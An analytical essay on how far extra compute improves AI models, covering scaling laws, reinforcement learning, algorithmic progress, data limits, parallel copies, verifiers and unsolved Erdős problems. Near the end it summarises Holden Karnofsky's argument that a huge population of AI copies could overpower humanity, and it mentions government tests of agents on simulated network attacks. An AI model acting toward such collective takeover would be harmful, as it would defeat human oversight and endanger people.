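Training Chinchilla took about 5.9 × 10^23 operations, which a zettaflop machine at full speed could do in ten minutes. On the corrected constants, its loss was 1.97, of which more compute could remove at most 0.16. With a million times more compute, the loss would fall to 1.83. The typical probability that the model gave to the right token would rise from 13.9% to 16.0%, and no amount of compute could raise it above 16.2%.

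These figures depend on a long extrapolation. Hoffmann's experiments went up to about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, while the millionfold case needs about 70 trillion parameters and 1.4 quadrillion tokens. The constants also change with the design of the experiment. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), fits on the same Wikipedia text gave a value for A of 239 with one design and 4.26 million with another. If researchers always increase the model and the text together, they can't tell which reduced the error, and many combinations of constants fit equally well. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) found that fits to models trained on ordinary amounts of text overestimate how much very long training helps.

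### From better predictions to useful answers

By the corrected formula, Chinchilla's loss is only 1.3% lower than Gopher's, but it scored 7.6 percentage points higher on the exam questions. So a small improvement in average prediction can come with a large improvement in abilities people care about.

One reason is that most tokens are either easy to predict, like the end of a common phrase, or unimportant, like the name a novelist chooses, which no model can guess. Only a small fraction of tokens test whether a model understands chemistry, so a model can get much better at predicting them without changing its average loss by much.

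Errors also add up over long tasks. A model that makes a mistake on 1% of steps has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without one. If its error rate falls by 30%, to 0.7%, the chance rises to 50%. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the chance is 90%. In real tasks, a model can notice and correct a mistake. But the example shows how steady progress on single steps can look like rapid progress on whole tasks.

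Since the formula for loss doesn't cover any of this, researchers estimate the link between compute and test scores directly. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the same exam, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They corrected the scores for guessing and compared models from the same period and the same developer. Ten times more training compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2.

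A model that starts at 30% on an exam would rise to 49% after one tenfold increase in training compute, then to 68%, 82% and 91% after the next three. In the middle of the range, each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points, as it would with logarithmic returns. The gains shrink near the top because the score can't exceed 100%. They would be large again on a new, harder exam, so the flattening may be a limit of the test rather than of the model.

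The effect is larger than average for small models and smaller than average for large ones. Among models from well-known developers, a tenfold increase in compute tripled the odds in the half trained with less compute, but multiplied them by only 1.6 in the half trained with more. Each half contains just 61 models, and many of the compute figures for large models are guesses. Even so, the gain from adding compute to the largest models is likely to be closer to 1.6 times than to threefold.

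### How far does reinforcement learning scale?

Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Post-training follows, and it increasingly consists of reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task such as a mathematical problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes the steps of successful attempts more likely. OpenAI used this method to create its reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer.

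The philosopher Toby Ord argued in two essays in autumn 2025 that reinforcement learning makes poor use of compute. In pretraining, the model gets a correction at every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write tens of thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right. Ord estimated that this reduces the information a model can learn from per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

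He then used charts that OpenAI had published for its reasoning models to estimate that reinforcement learning would need about a millionfold increase in compute to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next. That improvement had taken roughly a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute. If he is right, a person whose computing power grew a trillionfold could make six such improvements through pretraining but only two through reinforcement learning.

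Ord's argument about information is weaker than it sounds, because learning whether a proof works may be far more useful than learning which word comes next, so fewer bits may be enough. His estimate from the charts is a more serious objection, but it relies on a handful of results, and OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis of the best-known chart.

The early gains also required unusually little extra computing power. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of the computing power in a training run, a developer can increase it tenfold and raise the total by only 9%. Once it uses half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. The rapid progress of the first reasoning models is therefore a poor guide to how much later increases will improve models.

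Khatri, Madaan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), through experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time. As compute increased, the success rate followed an S-shaped curve and levelled off at a ceiling. Some changes to the method raised the ceiling, while others only helped the model approach it sooner. If a method has a low ceiling, adding compute will eventually stop improving the success rate.

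We can't yet say how these findings apply to the largest models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that companies publish too little about post-training compute for anyone outside to work out a reliable trend. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI.)

### How much compute do better methods save?

Algorithms have improved as well as compute. If a new method matches an old one with a third of the compute, its algorithmic efficiency is three times higher. The 2024 study *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that this efficiency rose about threefold per year between 2012 and 2023. More recent estimates vary widely.

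Most tests of AI models become too easy within a year or two, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on one scale. GPT-4 has 1.60 points on this scale and GPT-5 has 2.65. The paper also compares models within three families of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. Models in a family differ in size but share a training method, so the comparison isolates the effect of compute. A tenfold increase in training compute raised a model's score by about 0.39 points.

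The best models improved by about 0.30 points per year more than their growing compute could explain. A developer would need six times as much compute to get that gain from compute alone, so Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency rose sixfold per year. This estimate is very uncertain because the Llama families gave quite different values for how much added compute improves a model. Depending on the family, the yearly efficiency gain could be anywhere from nothing to fiftyfold.

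MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) instead measures how fast the compute needed to reach a fixed test score fell. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works on the dangers of advanced AI.) For each of several scores, it compares models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the score with less compute than any model before them. The median decline was sixteenfold per year. An average weighted by the author's judgement of which scores were most informative gave about sixtyfold. For the following year, he expected a twentyfold decline, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2 and 200.

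Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without particular inventions to measure how much compute each one saved, and added estimates from other studies for inventions they couldn't test. Their estimates account for a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1-fold per year.

| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Progress of the best models beyond what compute explains | Mostly 2023–2025 | 6× (1× to 50×) |
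| MIRI | Least compute needed to reach a score again | 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known inventions, tested or taken from other studies | 2012–2023 | 2.1× |

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Reaching a score for the first time is harder than reaching it again, because a later developer can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an earlier model's performance with 3% of its training compute. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models. The MIRI estimate covers every way of catching up, including distillation and reasoning training. Reasoning training reduces the training compute a model needs but increases the compute it uses for each answer. The MIRI figure would also be too high if developers had tuned their later models to the tests.

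Gundlach and colleagues, however, did not test improvements in training data, which may be the largest source of progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated the effects of data and model design by combining old and new designs with old and new collections of text. The oldest collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newest was drawn from the whole web by a program trained to pick out the pages that most improve a model. Changing the data accounted for most of the improvement. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is therefore a misleading name for all the progress that compute doesn't explain.

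The Epoch AI post gives its writer's personal best guess of a tenfold gain per year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. At that rate, ten times more compute is equivalent to one year of better methods, while at the rate given by Gundlach's team it is equivalent to three. At either rate, a person with vastly more compute than everyone else would have a long lead, but someone with only ten times more would soon lose their lead unless their own methods improved too.

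### Compute or secret technique?

Not all companies share their methods, so someone with a lot of computing power might still lack what the best developers know. Mertens and colleagues tried to measure how much these unshared methods matter by splitting the differences in capability between models into parts due to compute, progress shared by all developers, and each developer's own techniques, plus a remainder specific to each model.

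Across all 809 models, compute explained about a third of the differences in score, and developers' own techniques explained about a seventh. Microsoft stood out most among the companies with a reported figure, as its models used compute 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers. But Microsoft is known for its Phi models, which it trained on large amounts of text written by bigger models. Some of this efficiency therefore comes from the compute used to train those bigger models, which doesn't count towards Phi's total.

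Compute mattered much more at the frontier. Between Llama 2 in 2023 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in early 2025, the top score rose from 30% to 85% while training compute grew about 5,000-fold. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the added compute alone would have raised the score by more than it actually rose. Progress shared across the industry and companies' own techniques also helped, but GPT-4.5 scored lower than its compute, date and developer would predict.

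That shortfall may come from an error in the data. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's training compute, and the figure used here, about 4 × 10^27 operations, is a website's estimate. It is eight times the estimate given earlier for Grok 4, a later model that was also very large. If the true figure for GPT-4.5 were a tenth of the estimate, more than half of the shortfall and over a quarter of the gain attributed to compute would disappear. The general result is more reliable, because compute remained the largest influence at the frontier when the researchers left such estimates out.

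Below the frontier, technique mattered far more. The compute major developers needed to score 15% fell fiftyfold in about two years. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. This result is more encouraging for an individual because techniques developed elsewhere can make a modest computer much more useful, although they won't make it competitive with the largest ones.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

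Gundlach and colleagues found that many inventions save the same share of compute at every scale. Better ways of marking the position of words, for instance, gave a small, constant gain. The savings also overlapped, so using all the inventions together gave a 7.9-fold gain over an old type of model called an LSTM, rather than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate savings.

Nearly all language models since 2017 have used the transformer, whose main predecessor was the LSTM. A transformer's loss falls faster with compute than an LSTM's, so the gap between them widens as both get more compute. In the experiments, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. If both trends continued to the scale of a typical 2023 model, an LSTM would need 352 times as much compute as the early transformer.

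Hoffmann's correction to Kaplan's advice also matters more at larger scales, since the two recipes are nearly the same for a small model but diverge as the compute budget grows. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 scale. Together, the correction and the transformer account for 88% of the progress the researchers could explain, measured in orders of magnitude.

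Efficiency may therefore have risen steadily because companies kept building larger models, which made better use of two old ideas, rather than because researchers kept finding new ones. At 10^16 operations, which a home computer can easily perform, the total gain over the whole period might be only about twentyfold. The measured rate of progress also depends on which older model is used as the baseline. A modern transformer seems to get 63% more efficient every year as budgets grow when compared with an LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold, which makes the rate zero.

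The Epoch AI writer who guessed at a tenfold yearly gain accepts that such effects matter but doubts the exact numbers. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 operations, but the conclusions concern models trained with 100,000 times more compute. There is also contrary evidence. Capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

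Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* presents a review by University of Chicago researchers, who found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. Small experiments would have missed much of their value. If this effect is real, a sudden increase in compute would be worth more than today's scaling laws suggest, because whoever had it could discover which ideas work best at sizes nobody has tried. But finding those ideas would require many large training runs, most of which would fail.

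### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

For years, a leading company's newest model was usually the one trained with the most compute. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, appears to have broken this pattern. Epoch AI concluded that September that it had probably taken less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which came out about five months before it. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this.

Epoch AI's explanation was that reasoning training had changed where compute was most useful. OpenAI could make more progress by spending on post-training for a smaller model than by repeating a pretraining run as large as GPT-4.5's. Doing the same post-training on a model of GPT-4.5's size would have taken more money, experiments and time, while competitors were releasing new models every few months. Epoch AI expected total training compute to rise again once companies learned to use larger amounts of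 post-training.

GPT-5 scores 2.65 on the scale of Ho and colleagues, and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. Based on their average estimate of how much compute raises the score, a developer using GPT-4.5's methods would have needed about 28 times more compute to close this gap. Estimates based on the three Llama families range from 16 to over 100 times. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, which would account for most of the difference in score. Reasoning models also need more compute after training, because they do more computation for each answer.

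Training compute is therefore a poor way to rank models trained with different methods, though it still predicts results well when the method stays the same, as within a Llama family. The study by Mertens and colleagues doesn't conflict with the GPT-5 case, because it left out reasoning models and its data end five months before GPT-5's release. A private owner who repeated GPT-4.5's training run would have spent more than OpenAI spent training GPT-5 and ended up with a worse model.

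### When the text runs out

Under Hoffmann's rule, the amount of training text must grow in proportion to the model's size. His team projected that a model with 10 trillion parameters would need 1.3 × 10^28 operations and 216 trillion tokens. A zettaflop machine at full speed could perform the operations in five months, but the text is harder to find. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public human-written text, with a plausible range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

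At 20 tokens per parameter, 300 trillion tokens would be enough to train a model with 15 trillion parameters. This would take 2.7 × 10^28 operations, about 46,000 times the compute used to train Chinchilla. Beyond this point the text has run out, so the owner can enlarge the model but can't reduce the error due to limited text. Under the formula with the corrected constants, even an infinitely large model would remove only 54% of the remaining reducible error, slightly less than two more tenfold increases in compute would remove if text were unlimited. Someone who started with Chinchilla's compute and got a trillion times more would therefore get most of the benefit from the first five of the twelve tenfold increases.

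Several things can raise this limit, and the simplest is to reuse the same text. In experiments published in 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues found that a model trained on the same text up to four times learned almost as much as if the text had been new each time, but that further repetition soon lost its value. If this held at large scale, using the text four times would raise the limit on useful compute about sixteenfold, because the model could also be four times larger.

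Models can also write new training text. This clearly works when a small model learns from a better one, so a private owner could benefit from it. It is less clear how the best model could learn from its own writing, unless something outside it separates the good text from the bad. Reinforcement learning provides such a check where a program can verify the answer, as in mathematics and coding, but no such program exists for a business plan or a novel.

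*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, considers a harder version of the problem. AI systems may need millions of recorded examples of people doing every kind of job, and collecting them could take years or decades. The paper finds no convincing example of a data shortage severe enough to stop AI progress from speeding up, though it predicts that shortages will slow it down. The forum user who shared Millidge's essay was less optimistic, expecting data to run out between 2028 and 2031 and progress to become slower than most people think.

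The outcome depends mostly on how well generated data works outside mathematics and code, and there is too little public evidence to settle that. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including tasks for reinforcement learning, and that one supplier, Surge AI, had more than $1 billion in revenue. A person given a zettaflop machine could download the public web, but would still have to buy other data or find a way to make it.

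## What is gained by running a model longer or in many copies?

A person can use inference compute for one long run of an existing model, for many separate attempts at the same problem, or for a team of copies that divide the work. Hotz pictured his million Claudes as a team and expected them to do a year of human work in ten minutes.

### A year of work in ten minutes

Hotz's 50,000 workers could finish one worker's year of work in about ten minutes only if the work could be split into 50,000 independent pieces. Most projects have steps that must be done in order. A programmer can't test a program before writing it, and the test results determine what to write next.

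The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this point in 1967 about machines with several processors. If a share s of a job must happen in sequence, and N workers divide the rest perfectly, then:

time = T × (s + (1 − s)/N)

T is the time one worker would need alone. The table applies this formula, known as Amdahl's law, to a job that would take one person a year of nonstop work.

| Share that must happen in sequence | 100 workers | 1,000 workers | 50,000 workers |
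|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 days | 8.8 hours | 10.5 minutes |
| 0.1% | 4.0 days | 17.5 hours | 8.9 hours |
| 1% | 7.3 days | 4.0 days | 3.7 days |
| 10% | 40 days | 37 days | 36.5 days |

If 1% of a year's work must happen in sequence, 50,000 workers need 3.7 days to finish it. The first hundred workers cut the time from a year to about a week, and the other 49,900 save only another three and a half days. All 50,000 could finish within twenty minutes only if the job contained no more than about ten minutes of sequential work.

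A faster worker helps more at that point than another thousand workers. A copy that did the sequential steps ten times as fast as a person would cut the 3.7 days to about nine hours. But at 40 tokens per second, the rate assumed earlier for one Claude, a copy writes only 24,000 tokens in ten minutes. If any part of the job needs a longer chain of reasoning than that, no number of copies can finish the job in ten minutes. Compiling software, running tests and, often, having a person read the result also take time.

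The law limits the speedup less when the job grows with the machine. The computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with bigger computers usually take on bigger problems, and that the sequential part may take no longer than before. Searching every book in history has almost no sequential part. So Hotz's claim could be true of a year's worth of small, separate tasks, such as checking a huge pile of invoices, but it is false of the year a programmer spends on one large program.

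### How repeated attempts add up

The simplest way to use extra copies is to give them all the same problem and hope that one succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 1 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
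| 10% | 65% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| One in a million | 0.001% | 0.1% | 63% |
| Zero | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem, running a million copies can raise the chance that at least one succeeds to better than even. The extra copies don't help if ten would have solved the problem, or if the model can never solve it.

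This formula can produce logarithmic returns. If a collection has equal numbers of problems that a model solves once in 10 attempts, once in 100, once in 1,000 and so on, each tenfold increase in attempts lets the model solve about one more of these groups. The number of solved problems therefore rises by about the same amount each time.

On real sets of problems, running more copies of a model often helps less than its average score suggests, because some problems are much harder than others. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reanalysed answers that other researchers had published, including those of a small Meta model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to 128 competition mathematics problems. The model's average success rate across the problems was 27% per attempt. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one right answer for 96% of them. The actual figure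 was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

### Picking out the right answer

If a model produces a million wrong answers and one right one, the owner needs a way to find the right one. This verifier might be a set of software tests, a proof checker or another AI model acting as a judge.

Majority voting needs no separate way to check answers, because it chooses the answer that the most copies give. It works when the right answer is more common than any single wrong answer. If a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote among a million copies is almost certain to be wrong, which is worse than asking a single copy. On the mathematics problems that Iyengar studied, Llama eventually produced at least one right answer to 98% of them, but majority voting continued to get only about 43% right.

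A verifier can do better, but its own errors set a ceiling. Let τ be the share of right answers that it accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If the owner submits one of the accepted answers at random, the chance of being right can never exceed:

τp / (τp + f(1 − p))

Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the model is right 10% of the time, the chance of ending up with a right answer has a ceiling of 69%, however many copies run. Ten copies reach 55%, and a hundred reach the ceiling. If the model is right only once in a thousand attempts, the ceiling falls to 2%. Harder problems therefore need better verifiers. Someone using a million copies to find a one-in-a-million answer needs a verifier that passes fewer than one wrong answer in a million, or most of the answers that pass will be wrong.

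An experiment with geometry problems shows how soon drawing more answers from a model can stop helping. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) drew up to 16 answers to each of 441 hard problems and used a trained verifier to help pick one. Doubling the number of answers from 8 to 16 raised the share of problems with at least one right answer from 60.3% to 68.9%, but the accuracy of the chosen answer rose only from 37.9% to 38.0%.

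Asking more judges doesn't always help either. Suppose a model is right half the time, and each judge accepts 90% of the right answers. A third of the wrong answers are convincing, and each judge accepts those 70% of the time but always rejects the rest. With one judge, 79% of the accepted answers are right. A large panel that decides by majority accepts every right answer but also every convincing wrong one, so the figure drops to 75%. Iyengar found that real panels of AI judges lowered accuracy in this way on one set of mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions.

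### Copies that make the same mistakes

The formula for repeated attempts assumes they are independent. Copies of one model share the same parameters, so they share its gaps in knowledge and its habits. Randomness in the choice of each token makes their answers differ, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned.

Adding other models helps less than one might hope. Iyengar compared Llama with Gemma-7B, a small model from Google, and found a correlation of 0.80 between the rates at which they solved each problem, so they mostly struggled with the same ones. A second model is worth running only if it does well on the problems that the first still fails after many tries. AI judges also tend to make the same mistakes. On 500 mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted as correct by at least six of eight judges.

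A larger comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), covered more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to have more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. This makes combining several of the best models a less effective way to cancel out mistakes.

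The sameness extends to creative work. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time and collected 50 answers from each, using settings meant to encourage variety. Nearly all of the 1,250 answers described time as either a river or a weaver.

Hotz wants to have novels written, and one way to use more computing power for this is to generate many drafts and keep the best. Suppose the quality of a model's drafts follows a bell curve and a perfect critic picks the winner. The best of 100 drafts will on average be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million will be 4.9, so ten thousand times as many drafts roughly double the improvement. If the critic's ratings correlate only 0.5 with real quality, both gains halve. If the drafts are all much alike, the standard deviation is small, and so are the gains.

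### Sixty-eight unsolved problems

Repeated attempts work unusually well in mathematics because a computer can check a proof. In the programming language Lean, a proof is code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the previous ones. The kernel almost never accepts an invalid proof, so an owner could search through millions of attempts without having to weed out large numbers of plausible but wrong ones.

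*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used Lean to test AI models on unsolved problems. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed well over a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. From the 652 still open, Bloom chose 68 conjectures that he considered especially interesting and difficult. A human who settled any of them could expect to publish in a high-level journal. Bloom estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five problems of this quality (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026).

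Each model made one attempt at each conjecture and had to prove or disprove it in Lean. An attempt ended when the model succeeded, spent $300 or worked for 72 hours. The model could run code and read an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, but had no internet access or human help. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the company hadn't yet released, solved two of the 68 conjectures. Four other models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none.

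Adamczewski and Bloom then let Astra try again, often with more money and with changes to its set-up. It solved three more.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| No. 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| No. 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| No. 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
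| No. 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – | – |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about eleven times as much as the original run, and increased the number of conjectures solved from two to five. If we treat that as a tenfold increase in compute, it more than doubled the number solved. However, the extra attempts were unsystematic, and Epoch AI warns against treating their results as a score.

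Longer runs seem to have mattered more than repeated short ones. Astra never solved any of the three additional conjectures for less than $300. Further attempts on numbers 74 and 126, which it solved every time, only produced more proofs, and Bloom's first impression was that the six disproofs of number 74 contained only three distinct arguments. Starting all six attempts at once could still have saved time, since the fastest would have finished in five hours, compared with an average of eleven.

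Five hours is also the shortest time in the table, so Hotz would have had no solution after ten minutes, however many of these attempts he ran in parallel. Faster chips or a better division of labour might shorten the wait. Some of the time went on translating arguments into Lean, which can take a great deal of work. When an OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem, its written proof filled 18 pages, but the later Lean version needed 1.2 million lines because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet put into Lean. Astra may therefore have found arguments that it didn't have the resources to formalise.

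Lean also doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the original question. Adamczewski and Bloom describe earlier work in which another team's agent worked on an Erdős problem about the density of sets of numbers. The agent disproved the claim under one definition of density and proved it under a second, but the claim is still open under a third. After OpenAI published ten mathematical results in August 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) wrote that a mathematician must still judge whether a verified result matters.

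Some of the remaining conjectures were solved soon afterwards. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page that tracks the problems, listed 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October. OpenAI settled many of them that month in a single release of over 700 proofs, which it attributed to an unreleased model. We don't know how much compute OpenAI used, so we can't tell how much of this progress came from a better model and how much from more compute.

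Longer runs also improved results in tests outside mathematics. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, gave agents different token budgets for simulated attacks against computer networks. Agents generally completed more steps of an attack with larger budgets. The number of steps appeared to grow roughly logarithmically with the budget, and it hadn't levelled off at the largest budgets tested. Newer models also got further than older ones on the same budget.

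### Do teams of agents do better?

Members of a team can build on what the others find, which isn't possible in separate attempts. But a team can also lose time to coordination and pass mistakes from one member to the next.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on four sets of tasks, using models from three companies and similar compute budgets. On financial analysis, where agents can research different parts of a question separately, a team with a central coordinator scored about 80% higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step changed what was possible next, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. When the plan was split up, agents used more of their budget explaining things to each other and had less left for reasoning.

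Anthropic's engineers reported a similar advantage for broad research in June 2025. They built a system in which one Claude model plans a search and assigns parts of it to others. It beat a single agent by 90% on the company's own test, which included tasks such as finding the board members of every company in a large group. The system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about 4 times as many, so much of the improvement may have come from using more compute rather than from dividing the work. The engineers also thought that most programming tasks offered fewer opportunities for parallel work than research.

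First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on mathematical research problems, gave five systems ten problems whose solutions mathematicians knew but hadn't published. Thirty experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, a program built on Astra that uses far more compute on each problem, solved nine for $1,888.

ProofCouncil therefore solved two more problems at 52 times the cost. The test had only ten problems, but ProofCouncil had also finished two ahead of the OpenAI model in the previous round, so luck is a less likely explanation. In that earlier round, ProofCouncil solved seven problems for $3,200. In the next round, Astra, a newer model, solved seven on its own for about a ninetieth of that price, though the problems were different.

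Spending more didn't make up for a weak base model. Another team built a system on Kimi K3, the open-weight model that Tiny Corp's $30,000 machine is meant to run at home. The system cost about $2,000, slightly more than ProofCouncil, and every answer contained major errors. The two systems also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the model. But a private owner who could run only Kimi K3 shouldn't expect many copies to reproduce Astra's results.

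### The argument over a million copies

In surprisetalk's thread about Hotz's post, mysecretaccount accepted that a model can improve its output by revising it repeatedly. But he thought the model's ability limited this improvement, and that more rounds of revision could not produce new physics. He wrote that asking one Claude for new ideas and then asking it to rank them by novelty gives lacklustre results, and that adding more agents won't change that.

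A commenter called bitwize took the opposite view. He argued that a few copies of Claude working as agents can already tackle much bigger problems than a single prompt can, so a million copies arranged in layers should do far more. He compared this to a neural network, which combines many simple calculations into something capable. The analogy leaves out training, which adjusts all the parts of a network until they work well together, and nobody has trained a million Claudes as a team.

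In the Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues more carefully that a large enough group of AIs could be extraordinarily powerful even if no copy were smarter than a person. He imagines an AI that can do anything a person could do while working remotely. Using an estimate by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that the compute needed to train it could then run several hundred million copies for a year, which would be more than a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google.

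The same calculation gives a smaller number for recent models. At 40 tokens per second, a copy of a model like Kimi K3 uses about 2.6 × 10^20 operations in a year. By outside estimates, the compute used to train Grok 4 could run about 1.9 million such copies for a year, which is still as many workers as a very large company has. But Karnofsky assumes human-level workers, who can notice that a plan is failing, learn from colleagues and divide a job sensibly. The planning results of Kim and colleagues suggest that the teams they tested couldn't yet do this reliably, so his conclusion doesn't apply to a million copies of a current model.

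For work that splits into separate parts, bitwize is right. A thousand agents can read a thousand times as many documents as one, or check a thousand files of code for known kinds of error. He is also right about problems where each attempt has a small chance of success and a verifier can recognise a correct result. Running many copies can also show which problems models can solve. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes the observer Ryan Fedasiuk, who pointed out that two other models had since proved one of Astra's ten results in ordinary chats. Those models had the ability, but people didn't know to try them on that problem until Astra solved it.

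The evidence favours mysecretaccount on novels, business ideas and other work without a good verifier. His claim that a million copies would do no better than one is too strong, because a modest number of drafts and a decent critic do improve the result, but most of that benefit comes from the first hundred copies. He is also right about long chains of dependent steps, where a better model helps and a larger team may hinder progress.

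His example of new physics is harder to settle, because repeated attempts would help if the model's chance of success is tiny but not if it is zero. Astra's 172 failures on the 56 other Erdős conjectures are consistent with either. They make an average success rate above about 2% per attempt unlikely, but even at 1%, a hundred attempts would have a 63% chance of solving a typical conjecture. At $300 per attempt, a thousand attempts at each of the 51 conjectures still open at the end of October would cost about $15 million.

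## Could a huge increase make qualitatively new things possible?

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, asked what people could build with a trillion times more computing power and no new ideas. In his essay, "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute" (OOMs are orders of magnitude), a fairy makes every computer on Earth a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match. Researchers have about five years to use the extra power, but they can use only ideas that people really had by 2020. The largest AI projects of that period took around 10^23 operations, so in the story they take 10^35.

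Hotz's zettaflop machine would take about three million years to perform 10^35 operations. In one year it could perform about 3 × 10^28, or 100,000 times the training compute of GPT-3. For a private owner, it therefore matters whether Kokotajlo's conclusions would still hold for an increase closer to a millionfold.

### Five projects for a trillion times more compute

Kokotajlo sketched five projects. One of them, OmegaStar, is an enlarged version of AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II and has about 100 million parameters. Kokotajlo would give OmegaStar ten million times as many, roughly the number of connections in a human brain, and train it on all 30,000 games in the online shop Steam. It would also learn to predict text, images and video.

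Amp(GPT-7) begins with a language model that has over half a million times as many parameters as GPT-3. People would write a library of small jobs for it, such as checking one fact or running one web search, and combine them into organisations that do larger jobs, much as a company divides work between departments. A program would run 50,000 of these organisations, copy the best ones with changes, and repeat the process 50,000 times.

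Kokotajlo's Crystal Nights proposal, named after a short story, would evolve intelligent creatures in a planet-sized simulated world. Ajeya Cotra had estimated that natural evolution used more than 10^41 operations, assuming that an average of 10^21 animals with nervous systems like a tiny worm's were alive at once over a billion years. Kokotajlo's simulation would therefore have to be about a million times as efficient as nature.

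Skunkworks would use the same kind of search to engineer things like rocket engines. NASA once used a program to design a spacecraft antenna by simulating many variants and modifying the best. A pair of the resulting antennas was 93% efficient, compared with 38% for a pair designed by a contractor. Skunkworks would use simulations a million times more detailed.

Neuromorph would start from a scan of a human brain and fill in whatever the scan missed with plausible guesses. It would run the simulated brain for a year of simulated time to see whether it learned anything. A search program would then vary the guesses and try again, simulating ten billion brains in all.

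| Project | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| OmegaStar, games only | 30,000 games × 10^30 each | 3 × 10^34 |
| Amp(GPT-7), training | 6 × 10^17 parameters × 10^17 tokens | 6 × 10^34 |
| Amp(GPT-7), evolution | 2.5 billion runs × 10^8 calls × 6 × 10^17 per call | 1.5 × 10^35 |
| Crystal Nights | 10^25 per second for a billion years, divided by a million | 3 × 10^35 |
| Skunkworks | A million times more detail × a million designs | A trillion times a single simulation |
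| Neuromorph | 10^10 brains × 4 × 10^24 per simulated year | 4 × 10^34 |

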